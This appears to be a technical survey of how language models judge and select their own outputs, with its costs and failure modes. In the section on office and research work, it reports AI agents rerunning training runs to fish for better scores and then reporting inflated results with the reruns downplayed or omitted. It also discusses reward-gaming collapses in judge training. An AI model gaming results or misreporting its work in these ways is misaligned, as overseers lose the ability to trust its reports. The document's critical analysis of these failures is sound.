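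On a day with 10 attacks and 9,990 harmless alerts, the system passes on 96.9% of the attacks, or 9.7 on average. Its false alarm rate of 1.17% (12 in 1,022) produces 117 false alarms. Only 7.6% of the 127 alerts that reach an analyst are real, compared with 94.8% in the test. At ten minutes each, the false alarms take almost twenty hours of work a day.

This is the same calculation as for verifier gain, except that the base rate (the share of alerts that come from attacks) replaces the model's accuracy. The odds that an alert is real are about 83 times higher once it is reported (the recall divided by the false alarm rate), but they start at 1 to 999. With GPT-4.1's rates after self-review in the same conversation, the centre would each day catch 4.9 attacks and receive 635 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred reported alerts would be real.

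The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the reported alerts to be real. The short investigation appears to meet this standard, with one false alarm in 1,022, but it caught only 60% of the attacks. One false alarm is also too few to measure the rate, and the true rate could be as high as 0.5%, which would mean more than 50 false alarms a day.

If a second check's errors were unrelated to the first one's, requiring both checks to report an alert would cut false alarms from 117 a day to between one and two, and still catch 9.4 of the 10 attacks. The benefit would be smaller if both checks tended to get the same alerts wrong. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows how to estimate the benefit of repeated calls without making a long series of them. The rates at which one call is right and two calls are both right set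 limits on how much voting can add. A security centre could run two checks on a sample of alerts that analysts have already resolved and count how often both get the same alert wrong.

### Choosing patches by running them

For software, a system can often test a claim by running the code instead of asking a model to judge it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) compared two ways of sorting 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. When language models decided which warnings to dismiss, they dismissed 11 to 18 of the real bugs, depending on the model. In the other method, the model only prepared the relevant code for a program analyser, which dismissed a warning if it could show that the error was impossible. This method missed no real bugs and removed 78 to 102 of the false alarms.

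The language models' decisions were still 2.0 to 5.5 points more accurate overall, because the models removed more false alarms and most of the warnings were false alarms. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between such systems when missing a bug is much worse than doing an unnecessary review.

The largest test of running code was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition held by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The organisers had planted most of the vulnerabilities.

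According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), all seven systems checked a candidate patch by building the software and replaying an input that had triggered the flaw. Six also ran the project's own tests. V1, by contrast, compared patches by their text alone. Several of the seven systems repeated the check with more triggering inputs before submitting a patch, and two ran the patched program on random inputs for a few minutes to see whether it still crashed. Three also used a language model as a judge, for example to assess whether a patch fixed the cause of the flaw.

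The teams also chose among patches differently. Team Atlanta, which won, ran up to eight patching agents and stopped when one produced a passing patch. Shellphish kept all its passing patches, waited at least an hour, and ranked them by how many crash-triggering inputs each one stopped. This ranking favors patches that fix the shared cause of several crashes, and it doesn't rely on a model to judge them.

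Many wrong patches still passed checks that ran the code. In separate experiments on the competition's vulnerabilities, the researchers gave two patching agents the triggering inputs and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. Of those patches, 20 of Claude Code's 53 were wrong, as were 26 of a simpler agent's 57. Some put a fixed limit on a loop instead of correcting the reason it never ended. Another stopped an attack on archive files but altered how the program handled ordinary links, a change that no test case would reveal.

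*PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it stops the triggering input and passes the tests, and "semantically correct" if it repairs the flaw. Team Atlanta's report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), counts plausible patches for 42 vulnerabilities, of which 31 earned points after the organisers inspected them. Zhang and colleagues, who counted differently, found that 83.8% of the team's patches were correct. The other teams' accuracy ranged from 23.3% to 100%, but a few bursts of bad submissions account for most of the lowest results, so the figures are a poor measure of the checking methods.

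These wrong patches impose the kind of limit that Stroebl and colleagues described for unit tests. Testing with more varied inputs can reduce the number of wrong patches that pass. A model's judgement may help with questions the tests leave open, such as whether a patch fixes the cause or only the symptom, but the competition did not test the judges separately.

In another task, the organisers sent the systems 13 static-analyser alerts, 8 of them valid, and asked which were real. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 right, while calling every alert valid would have scored 8. Three other systems relied mainly on finding an input that triggered the reported flaw. Two of these made no mistakes but answered only 7 alerts and 1 alert. The third, Team Atlanta, answered 8 and got 2 wrong by matching a real crash to an invalid alert. A triggering input is strong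 evidence that some flaw exists, but failing to find one does not show that the code is safe, so these systems could not confirm that the five invalid alerts were false.

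## Models trained to judge themselves, and self-judging in working systems

Most of the experiments so far used models as their developers released them. A developer can also train a model to judge its own work, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. To reward good judgements, the developer needs a way to tell which ones are good. If the only evidence is the model's own judgement, training may make the model more confident without making it more accurate, so it matters a lot where a method brings in information from outside the model.

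An early method used very little outside data. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on answers that people had written and ranked. The model then wrote several answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5, and further training made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely than answers like the lowest-scoring one. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by another model. The human data came only at the start, so nothing later in the loop could correct a mistake that the model made when writing an answer and missed when scoring it.

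### Programs checked by tests

Singh and colleagues, whose V1 tournament picks among a model's candidates by comparing them in pairs, also trained a model to make such comparisons. Their training method, V1-PairRL, rewards one model for two tasks at once:

total objective = solving objective + λ × judging objective,

where λ sets how much the judging counts. At each step, Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes four programs for a problem, and test cases show which of them are correct. The model then reads the programs in pairs and gives each one a score, which the software converts to a scale from 0 to 1. A correct program should get a 1 and an incorrect one a 0. The judge earns 1 minus its distance from the right score, averaged over the two programs, but a score that is off by more than 0.2 earns nothing. If it gives a correct program 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.1, the reward is 0.9. If it gives the incorrect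 one 0.4 instead, the reward is 0.45.

The tests serve as the external ground truth for both tasks. If they pass a wrong program, the judge is rewarded for accepting it. Stroebl and colleagues found that unit tests often pass wrong programs.

Without the 0.2 cut-off, training collapsed and the judge gave every program a score of about 0.5. That score earns half the reward whether the program is right or wrong, so a judge that can't yet tell the difference loses nothing by giving it, but the scores are useless for choosing a program. With the cut-off, a score near 0.5 earns nothing, so the judge can earn a reward only by giving a confident score.

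Another collapse is possible because the same model writes the programs it judges. If training includes pairs of two incorrect programs, the model can collect judging rewards by writing empty or obviously broken programs and then marking them as wrong. Singh and colleagues therefore train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. But the judge then gets no practice comparing two incorrect programs, and such pairs are common when a problem is hard. In the meeting-room pool, they make up 66 of the 120 possible pairs.

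V1-PairRL also made the model more accurate with a single attempt. The model scored higher than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench v5, 2.7 on LiveCodeBench v6 and 8.7 on CodeContests, even though V1-PairRL used only four attempts and four judging calls per training problem, while ordinary reinforcement learning used eight attempts. It also scored higher when both models wrote sixteen programs and chose one by the same tournament. But each model chose from its own programs, and the V1-PairRL model's were better to begin with, so this comparison doesn't show how much its judgement had improved. Measuring that would require both models to rank the same set of programs.

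Singh and colleagues also trained a version that judged programs one at a time. After selection, it scored 47.4% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 53.9% for V1-PairRL, and it trailed by 6.8 and 7.3 points on the other two benchmarks. They also tested training the judge on programs the model had written before training began, instead of on its latest ones. This lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, probably because a model's typical mistakes change as it improves.

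### Proofs marked by mathematicians

Tests cannot check a mathematical proof written in ordinary language, and many proofs have no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Khullar and colleagues measured similar leniency when models rated their own code patches in the reply that contained them.

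Mathematicians provided the ground truth by marking a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier read a proof, listed its problems and gave a mark. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the mathematicians' mark, so it could get full reward for marking a flawed proof correctly even if it had invented the flaw it listed.

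To discourage the verifier from inventing flaws, the mathematicians also graded its written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that inventing a flaw lowers the reward. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's marks stayed as accurate as before. However, the 0.96 comes from the meta-verifier's own grades, which the verifier had been trained to raise.

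The model that writes the proofs, the generator, then learned to mark itself. It writes a proof followed by an assessment, and its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-mark) × (grade of the self-assessment).

The accuracy of the self-mark is again 1 minus its distance from the verifier's mark. If the written self-assessment gets full marks, the rewards are:

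| Verifier's mark for the proof | Generator's mark for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator earns 0.24 for admitting that a proof has failed and nothing for claiming that the same proof succeeded. But the reward does not train it to express doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being right and a 40% chance of being worthless. A self-mark of 1 earns an average of 0.144 from the second term, while a self-mark of 0.5 earns 0.12. A generator that maximises its reward will therefore give itself full marks whenever a proof is more likely right than wrong, so a single perfect self-mark is modest evidence that the proof is right.

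As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to mark, and Shao and colleagues gradually automated the work. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If it confirms no reported problem, the proof counts as correct. The remaining cases go to a mathematician or are thrown out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. Shao and colleagues state that the automatic marks agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures. As with rankings, repeating the analysis doesn't help with a flaw that the verifier always misses. A proof with such a flaw enters the training data as correct and trains the next verifier to miss it too.

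Their first test of the finished model is partly circular for the same reason. The generator made 32 attempts at each of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It revised each attempt up to seven times, stopping when it gave itself full marks. Proofs scored higher with more revisions, and those it marked highest scored well above the average. But the final verifier gave these scores, and the generator had learned to imitate its standards.

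The contest results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded them. The generator wrote 64 proofs for each contest problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the flaws it had found, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90.

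Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that for the others the generator typically found the real faults in its own work. A reliable self-judge should behave this way, but only four of these 24 problems were unsolved or partly solved, too few to estimate how often the model would approve a wrong proof. The results also combine trained judgement with a very large number of attempts and revisions. Grading a random proof from each final pool would have shown how much selection contributed.

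### Reference solutions as a teacher

Expert marks are expensive, and an answer key shows that a solution is wrong but not where. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a less expensive way to get detailed criticism. A model that cannot find the flaw in its own solution can often find it when shown a correct solution, because it then only has to compare the two.

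The method uses two copies of one model. The teacher is given the problem, the attempted solution and a reference solution, while the student is given only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. A second reward favours verdicts that agree with the answer key. The external information about correctness comes from the reference solutions and final answers, which the student no longer needs after training.

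Wu and Raghunathan tested this with Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. The hard set contained problems the model had solved in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts, and the hardest set contained problems it had never solved. The model wrote a solution, the judge accepted it or sent it back with feedback, and the model revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On the hard set, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest set, the trained judge roughly doubled accuracy, but only to 5.5%. Without a judge, Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 17.8% on the hard set and 2.7% on the hardest.

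The gains were larger on a benchmark of science questions, which the researchers divided in the same way:

| Setting | Hard questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without a judge | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| With its own untrained judgement | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| With the trained judge | 42.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-32B without a judge | 25.1% | 8.9% |

The untrained judge approved wrong answers, and on the mathematics problems its scores rose over the rounds while accuracy hardly changed. When the two judges accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained judge were three to five times as likely to be correct. The trained judge's acceptances also became more reliable in later rounds.

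A judge can help a revision loop through correct verdicts or useful criticism. To separate the two effects, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the judge's verdicts with the true ones. On the hard set, the untrained model's feedback then raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a notice saying only that the solution seemed incorrect, and the trained judge's feedback added another 3.2 points. Rewarding correct verdicts alone had helped only slightly. They also tried grading the judge's feedback with a meta-verifier, as Shao and colleagues had done, and saw little effect. However, they used GPT-5.2 instead of a meta-verifier trained on experts' grades, so their result is weak evidence about the original method.

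The trained judge also improved selection among independent solutions. Whether selection or revision worked better depended on how the model writing the solutions had been trained. With the original Qwen3-8B, revising one solution repeatedly worked better than choosing among the same number of independent attempts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the first attempt, the model made poor use of feedback, and selection worked better.

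Wu and Raghunathan then trained the author as well, with the judge fixed and its feedback available during training. The reward depended only on whether the last answer matched the answer key, so a lenient judge could not inflate it. They started from a model that had stopped improving with ordinary reinforcement learning. The accuracy of its first attempts, made before any judging, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard set and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest.

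Most of that improvement did not depend on a trained judge. Across both sets, first attempts were right 23.7% of the time before this training, 29.8% after training with the model's own untrained feedback, and 31.2% after training with the trained judge's feedback. The judge's quality mattered more when the model revised its work. After 20 rounds, the model trained with untrained feedback reached 39.4%, and the one trained with the trained judge's feedback reached 43.3%. Even a mediocre critic can help a model learn when an answer key decides the reward, but the critic has to be right more often when there is no key.

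### Research mathematics

Several systems for difficult mathematics use the same cycle of writing, checking and revising, without an answer key. Huang and Yang (2025) built one around Gemini 2.5 Pro for the 2025 IMO. The model writes a proof, checks it for faults in a separate call, revises it, and accepts it after repeated checks find nothing serious. This system solved five of the six problems. An internal Google DeepMind system also reached the gold-medal standard that year with proofs in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can check complex proofs.

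Research problems, unlike contest problems, are not known to have solutions of moderate length. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe Aletheia, a system in which a Gemini model generates, verifies and revises solutions. They ran it on 700 questions listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Experts graded 200 of the solutions that passed the system's own checks. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. Only 13 (6.5%) answered the question Erdős meant, and the other 50 correct solutions answered an unintended reading of it. A verifier that misreads the problem in the same way as the generator will approve such a solution, however carefully it checks each step.

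Of the accepted solutions, 31.5% are correct. How much the checks helped also depends on the share that were correct before checking. If 5% of the unchecked solutions were correct, the checks multiplied the odds of correctness by about nine. If 30% were correct, the checks added almost nothing. To estimate that share, experts would have to grade a random sample of the rejected solutions too. At 5%, the checks would be a useful filter because experts would have far fewer solutions to read, but about two thirds of the solutions that passed would still be wrong.

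### Office and research work

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. A model's score is the share of the requirements for an employee's work that its output meets, and anything below 100% would go back for revision (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer and older models met the employee standard.

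On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. The first tendency would be a good reason to make several attempts if the model could choose well among them, but it does not show that self-ranking would have helped. To test that, graders would have to mark every attempt so that the model's choice could be compared with a random one and with the best one.

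The model's preference for its own output could be favouritism or poor taste. In the October tests, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart crammed with information, while a staff designer made a simple one. A judge that prefers crowded charts would choose the crowded one regardless of who made it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the control that Roytburg and colleagues used, which was a similarly bad answer by another author.

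One of the October failures shows how a model can misread evidence about its own work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Rereading the write-up alone might not have caught the mistake, because the failures were real and only the explanation was wrong, but checking the settings would have.

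Selecting results by a noisy score can also be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a better method for training language models. When they made little progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and reported inflated results. In its working notes, Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

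Suppose a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, even if the agent has changed nothing. Reporting that score overstates the method's performance, because the next person to use it can expect only the average. Choosing the best of ten programs is different, because the user receives the chosen program, which can be better than the others. Scoring the method on a fresh run that played no part in the choice would remove the bias.

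Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them. Fable's method produced no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain of a published human-devised method, but only 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training and removed the effect of the reruns. The researchers had to check each result themselves to learn this.

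## What the extra judging costs

Returning the best of sixteen answers means paying to generate all sixteen, and then for the calls that compare them. The same money could buy more candidates, a stronger model or a person's time, so judging has to be worth its price as well as accurate.

### Counting the calls

For N candidates, one round of pointwise judging takes N calls, and comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2. In a tournament such as V1, the developer sets the number of calls as a multiple of N, and Singh and colleagues used between N and 3N. SCORPIO, which judges random groups of K candidates for M rounds, takes MN/K calls.

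| Method | Calls for 16 candidates | Calls for 128 candidates | Ratings per candidate, with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one round | 16 | 128 | 1 |
| Groups of four, three rounds | 12 | 96 | 3 |
| Tournament with 3N comparisons | 48 | 384 | 6 |
| All pairs | 120 | 8,128 | 15 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the pool size, so comparing every pair is practical only for small pools. Groups of four need the fewest calls, but three rounds give each candidate only three ratings, compared with six in the tournament. Getting six ratings per candidate from groups of four would take 24 calls.

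### A worked bill

Calls also differ in length, so Buvanesh and colleagues measure cost in dollars. In September 2026 they found that GPT-OSS-20B cost $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million output tokens. The estimate here assumes that the model writes 10,000 tokens for each of sixteen candidates, mostly reasoning that is not shown to the judge. It also assumes that each judging call contains a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token solution from each candidate, and that the judge writes 3,000 tokens per call.

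One pairwise comparison then costs $0.000075 for the 2,500 tokens the judge reads and $0.0003 for the 3,000 it writes.

| Item | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the candidates | 16 | $0.016 |
| Pointwise judging, one round | 16 | $0.006 |
| Groups of four, three rounds | 12 | $0.005 |
| Tournament | 48 | $0.018 |
| All pairs | 120 | $0.045 |

The tournament brings the total to $0.034, about 34 times the price of a single attempt. The judge's output makes up 80% of the cost of each comparison, so shortening its reasoning saves more than shortening its input.

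The tournament would cost $0.044 if the judge read the candidates' full reasoning, at 10,000 tokens per candidate. Buvanesh and colleagues avoided this by showing the judge only the final part of GPT-OSS-20B's response, or only the code. Qwen3.5-4B doesn't separate its reasoning from its answer, so they had it summarise each response first and included the cost of the summaries in the total.

The price for groups of four is the least certain, because a judge will probably write more when comparing four programs than when comparing two. At 6,000 tokens per call, three rounds would cost $0.009, which is still half the price of the tournament.

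### Another sample or another check

Under these assumptions, the money spent on the tournament would buy 18 more candidates. Every method should therefore have the same budget in a fair test of judging.

When Singh and colleagues allowed each method 64 calls, pairwise judging beat pointwise judging by about 12 points on programming problems. But counting calls ignores the difference in cost between writing a solution and judging one. At the prices above, the pairwise method's 16 solutions and 48 comparisons would cost $0.034, and the pointwise method's 32 solutions and 32 scores would cost $0.043. Pairwise judging would then be cheaper as well as more accurate, although it could cost more with a model that writes short solutions and long verdicts.

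Buvanesh and colleagues compared total dollar costs, including the cost of writing 128 candidates. SCORPIO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of V1 or pointwise judging, whichever was stronger, at a total cost 17% to 42% lower. Writing the candidates costs the same for every method, so the percentage saved on judging alone is larger. If judging is half the bill, cutting the total by 30% means cutting the cost of judging by 60%.

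Changing the judge can help more than adding calls. When GPT-OSS-20B ranked Qwen3.5-4B's candidates instead of Qwen ranking its own, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench v6. GPT-OSS-20B also cost less per token than Qwen, which was priced at $0.20 per million tokens for both input and output. A judge that reasons at greater length could cancel those savings by using more tokens.

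Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on majority vote or on judging. (Singhi's group is not the one behind V1.) One model wrote the solutions and also judged them one at a time, checking each solution repeatedly and averaging the verdicts. If a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

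S(1 + λV),

where one unit is the cost of writing a solution. A majority vote over S solutions costs only S.

For a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to judge, λ was 2, so a solution with 32 checks cost 65 units. With that many checks, judging matched majority vote using a quarter as many solutions, which sounds efficient but takes about sixteen times as much computing. Fewer checks per solution reduced the disadvantage without removing it:

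| Model and test | Computing needed to match the vote's best result | Computing needed for a clear gain | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | Almost 100% |

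The gains on MATH are small in absolute terms, since 3.8% of the 128 test problems is about five. The AIME 2024 result suggests that judging helped most on hard problems. Judging also becomes the better use of money once voting stops improving, which happened at around 128 solutions on MATH. Training the judge reduced the computing it needed by a factor of up to 16.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between writing solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. At ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks of each one.

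*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a newer study, found that no such rule works everywhere. It examined answers by Llama 3.1 70B to MATH500 and to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each judging call went to one of eight judge models at random, and a majority vote decided whether to accept an answer. With the number of candidate answers fixed, increasing the calls per candidate from one to nine changed accuracy on MATH500 by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, the same increase raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

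The judges' mistakes explain the difference. On MATH500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single call did. On GPQA, nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one did.

But nine calls are expensive. Iyengar priced a judging call the same as writing an answer, so a candidate with nine calls costs ten units instead of two, and the budget covers only a fifth as many candidates. The table gives the average loss in accuracy compared with the best possible plan for the same budget:

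| Rule | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judging call per candidate | 0.10 points | 2.58 points |
| Nine judging calls per candidate | 1.69 points | 3.84 points |
| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 points | 1.20 points |
| SPLIT, Iyengar's planner | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |

SPLIT estimates the error rates of the model and its judges from problems with known answers, then predicts which plan will work best. The estimates need a lot of data. On MATH500, they used 32 labelled answers for each of 250 problems, or 8,000 in total, so SPLIT makes sense only for a system that will answer many more questions of the same kind.

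Judging can also hurt results when the model makes very few attempts. With one attempt at each software issue in SWE-bench Verified, using a judge to filter the patches lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to use instead.

Moderate settings also worked best in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), where a separately trained verifier guides each reasoning step. With a budget of 36 units, accuracy was usually highest with six to nine lines of reasoning and four to six options at each step.

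### Cheaper signals than a written verdict

Most of the cost of judging comes from the text the judge writes, and several methods avoid that text altogether. Self-certainty, the measure proposed by Kang and colleagues, uses probabilities that the model computed while writing the candidate. For a response of n tokens and a vocabulary of W tokens, it is

self-certainty = −(1/(nW)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(W·pᵢⱼ),

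where pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i. The score is zero if the model considers every token equally likely, and it rises as the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give a score of 0.05, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

A simpler measure uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, that measure did not clearly separate correct responses from incorrect ones, and it favoured responses that gave no answer. Self-certainty was higher on average for correct responses. In one example, a mistake in the first step of a solution also lowered the score of the later steps, although their calculations were right.

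To combine self-certainty with majority vote, Kang and colleagues give (N − r + 1)^p votes to the candidate ranked r out of N. Setting p to 0 gives an ordinary majority vote, and a very large p selects the most confident candidate's answer. With eight candidates and p = 2, the votes are 64, 49, 36 and so on, the same weights Ji and colleagues used to combine voting with a judge's ranking. The method needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so it suits models that developers run themselves.

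RISC, the trained ranker of Marina and colleagues, compares the answers in a pool using five measurements:

- the length of the answer
- its number of votes relative to the leading answer
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
- whether any step strays from the rest of the reasoning
- how many intermediate steps its supporting solutions share

A tiny language model with 22.7 million parameters converts the text into numbers for the last three. The ranker learns from questions with known answers how much weight to give each measurement. The table, worked out from the published savings for Llama 3.1 8B, gives the number of samples that majority vote needs to match it:

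| Samples used by RISC | PopQA | HotpotQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 35 | 20 | 14 |
| 15 | 50 | 42 | 21 |

HotpotQA and PopQA are both sets of factual questions. The savings are smaller on mathematics, so the benefit depends on the task. Like majority vote, RISC works only when final answers can be matched.

A small model can also learn to score each solution directly. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads a solution and outputs a single number. Scoring 32 solutions took 2% as much computing as writing them. A single round of written judgements by a trained 32-billion-parameter judge took over 50% more computing than writing the solutions.

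On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, choosing the solution with the highest score was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for majority vote. Choosing the answer whose solutions had the highest total score was right 68.8% of the time. As with self-certainty, the score takes little compute but was more useful for weighting votes than for picking a single solution.

A scorer that works well on one task may fail on another. Iyengar tested a scorer that combines several judges and reward models. It picked correct answers 86% to 93% of the time on MATH500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it reached about 43%, worse than a single judging call.

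### Stopping early

A system can also save money by not finishing every candidate. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) had a small reasoning model write several solutions to a mathematics problem at the same time. Whenever a solution reached a word such as "Wait", the software prompted the model for its answer so far, and a separate verifier estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Once any estimate passed a chosen threshold, the model stopped working on all the solutions.

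The verifier is a single trained layer that reads the model's internal representations of every answer so far, so it can use agreement among the candidates as evidence. It reached the same accuracy as other verifiers in less than half the time. With sixteen candidates, one judgement took 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a language model that writes out its comparison, which would be far too slow to repeat at every pause. The threshold for accepting an answer needs to be set carefully, because each intermediate answer is another chance to accept a wrong one.

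A simpler rule is to stop at the first accepted answer. In Iyengar's simulations of programming problems, where tests determined which answers were accepted, this rule gave about the same accuracy and cost 5% to 25% less.

Dropping weak solutions partway through also saves tokens, but judging them uses some of the savings. When Buvanesh and colleagues compared SCORPIO with a method that drops solutions according to token probabilities, they let that method start with twice as many solutions so that both would use a similar amount of compute.

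### Waiting time

Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but not the bill, and one processor can handle only so many calls at once. Montgomery and colleagues measured the time needed for AIME 2025 problems on a single Nvidia H100 chip:

| Candidates | Writing them | Judging each one twice in writing | Scoring them with the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 s | 552 s | 0.05 s |
| 4 | 288 s | 656 s | 0.2 s |
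| 16 | 783 s | 1,826 s | 0.8 s |
| 32 | 1,434 s | 3,424 s | 1.7 s |

Writing four solutions took hardly longer than writing one, but writing sixteen took almost three times as long as one. With written judgements, a user would wait 43 minutes for the best of sixteen, compared with less than five minutes for a single answer. In about 14 minutes, the chip could either write two solutions and judge them twice, or write sixteen and score them with the small model. The second option, combined with voting, was up to 15.3% more accurate.

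How long the judging takes also depends on whether the calls can run in parallel. V1 chooses each new set of pairs based on the results so far, so its rounds have to run one after another. If every round pairs off all sixteen candidates, 48 comparisons take six rounds. SCORPIO's groups are random and don't depend on earlier scores, so with enough hardware all of its calls could run at once.

Judging can save time if it replaces slower work. Singh and colleagues added pairwise judging to Recursive Self-Aggregation, a method that merges answers. On AIME 2025, the combination reached 93.3% accuracy in less time than merging alone took to reach a similar level. Pointwise judging made the process slower.

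### Cost per correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both accuracy and price by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer. In tests of models from 2024 on six benchmarks, taking a majority vote over three or four answers did not lower this cost on any benchmark. Having a model revise its own answer lowered the cost by 24.9% on GPQA and 6.7% on a test of social bias, but did not lower it on the other four.

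Writing N candidates takes about N times as much compute as writing one, while the chance that at least one is correct is at most N times as high. Choosing among finished candidates, whether by voting or with a judge, therefore can't lower the compute needed per correct answer, even if the judge is perfect and uses no compute. Revision can lower it, because it may produce a correct answer that wasn't among the candidates.

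Selection can still pay for itself by reducing the number of wrong answers that someone has to deal with. Suppose a single attempt is right 50% of the time, the best of sixteen chosen by tournament is right 70% of the time, and a person spends a dollar's worth of time reviewing each answer:

| | Single attempt | Sixteen candidates and a tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost per answer | $0.001 | $0.034 |
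| Computing cost per correct answer | $0.002 | $0.049 |
| Cost per correct answer, including review | $2.00 | $1.48 |

The tournament costs more to compute, but it is cheaper overall once a review costs more than about eight cents.

A developer choosing between two ways of judging should look at the cost of each additional correct answer. With GPT-OSS-20B on CodeContests, pairwise judging was 7.3 points more accurate than pointwise judging. If the pairwise tournament used 48 comparisons at the prices assumed above, it cost about 1.2 cents more per problem, or 17 cents for each additional correct program. Comparing all 120 pairs would add another 2.7 cents per problem, so accuracy would have to rise by a further 16 points to match that rate.
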